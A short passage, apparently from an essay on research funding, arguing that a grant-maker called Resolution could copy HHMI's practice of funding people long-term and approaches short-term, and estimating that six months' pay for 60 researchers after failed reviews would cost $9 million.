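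This would combine long promises to people with short promises to approaches, which is close to what HHMI did. It also needs HHMI's practice of continuing to pay people for two years after a failed review, because few researchers will admit that their approach has failed if they would lose their salary the next month. Two years of pay would be very expensive at Resolution's size, but six months' pay for 60 people at an assumed $300,000 a year would cost $9 million, or about 6% of the grant.
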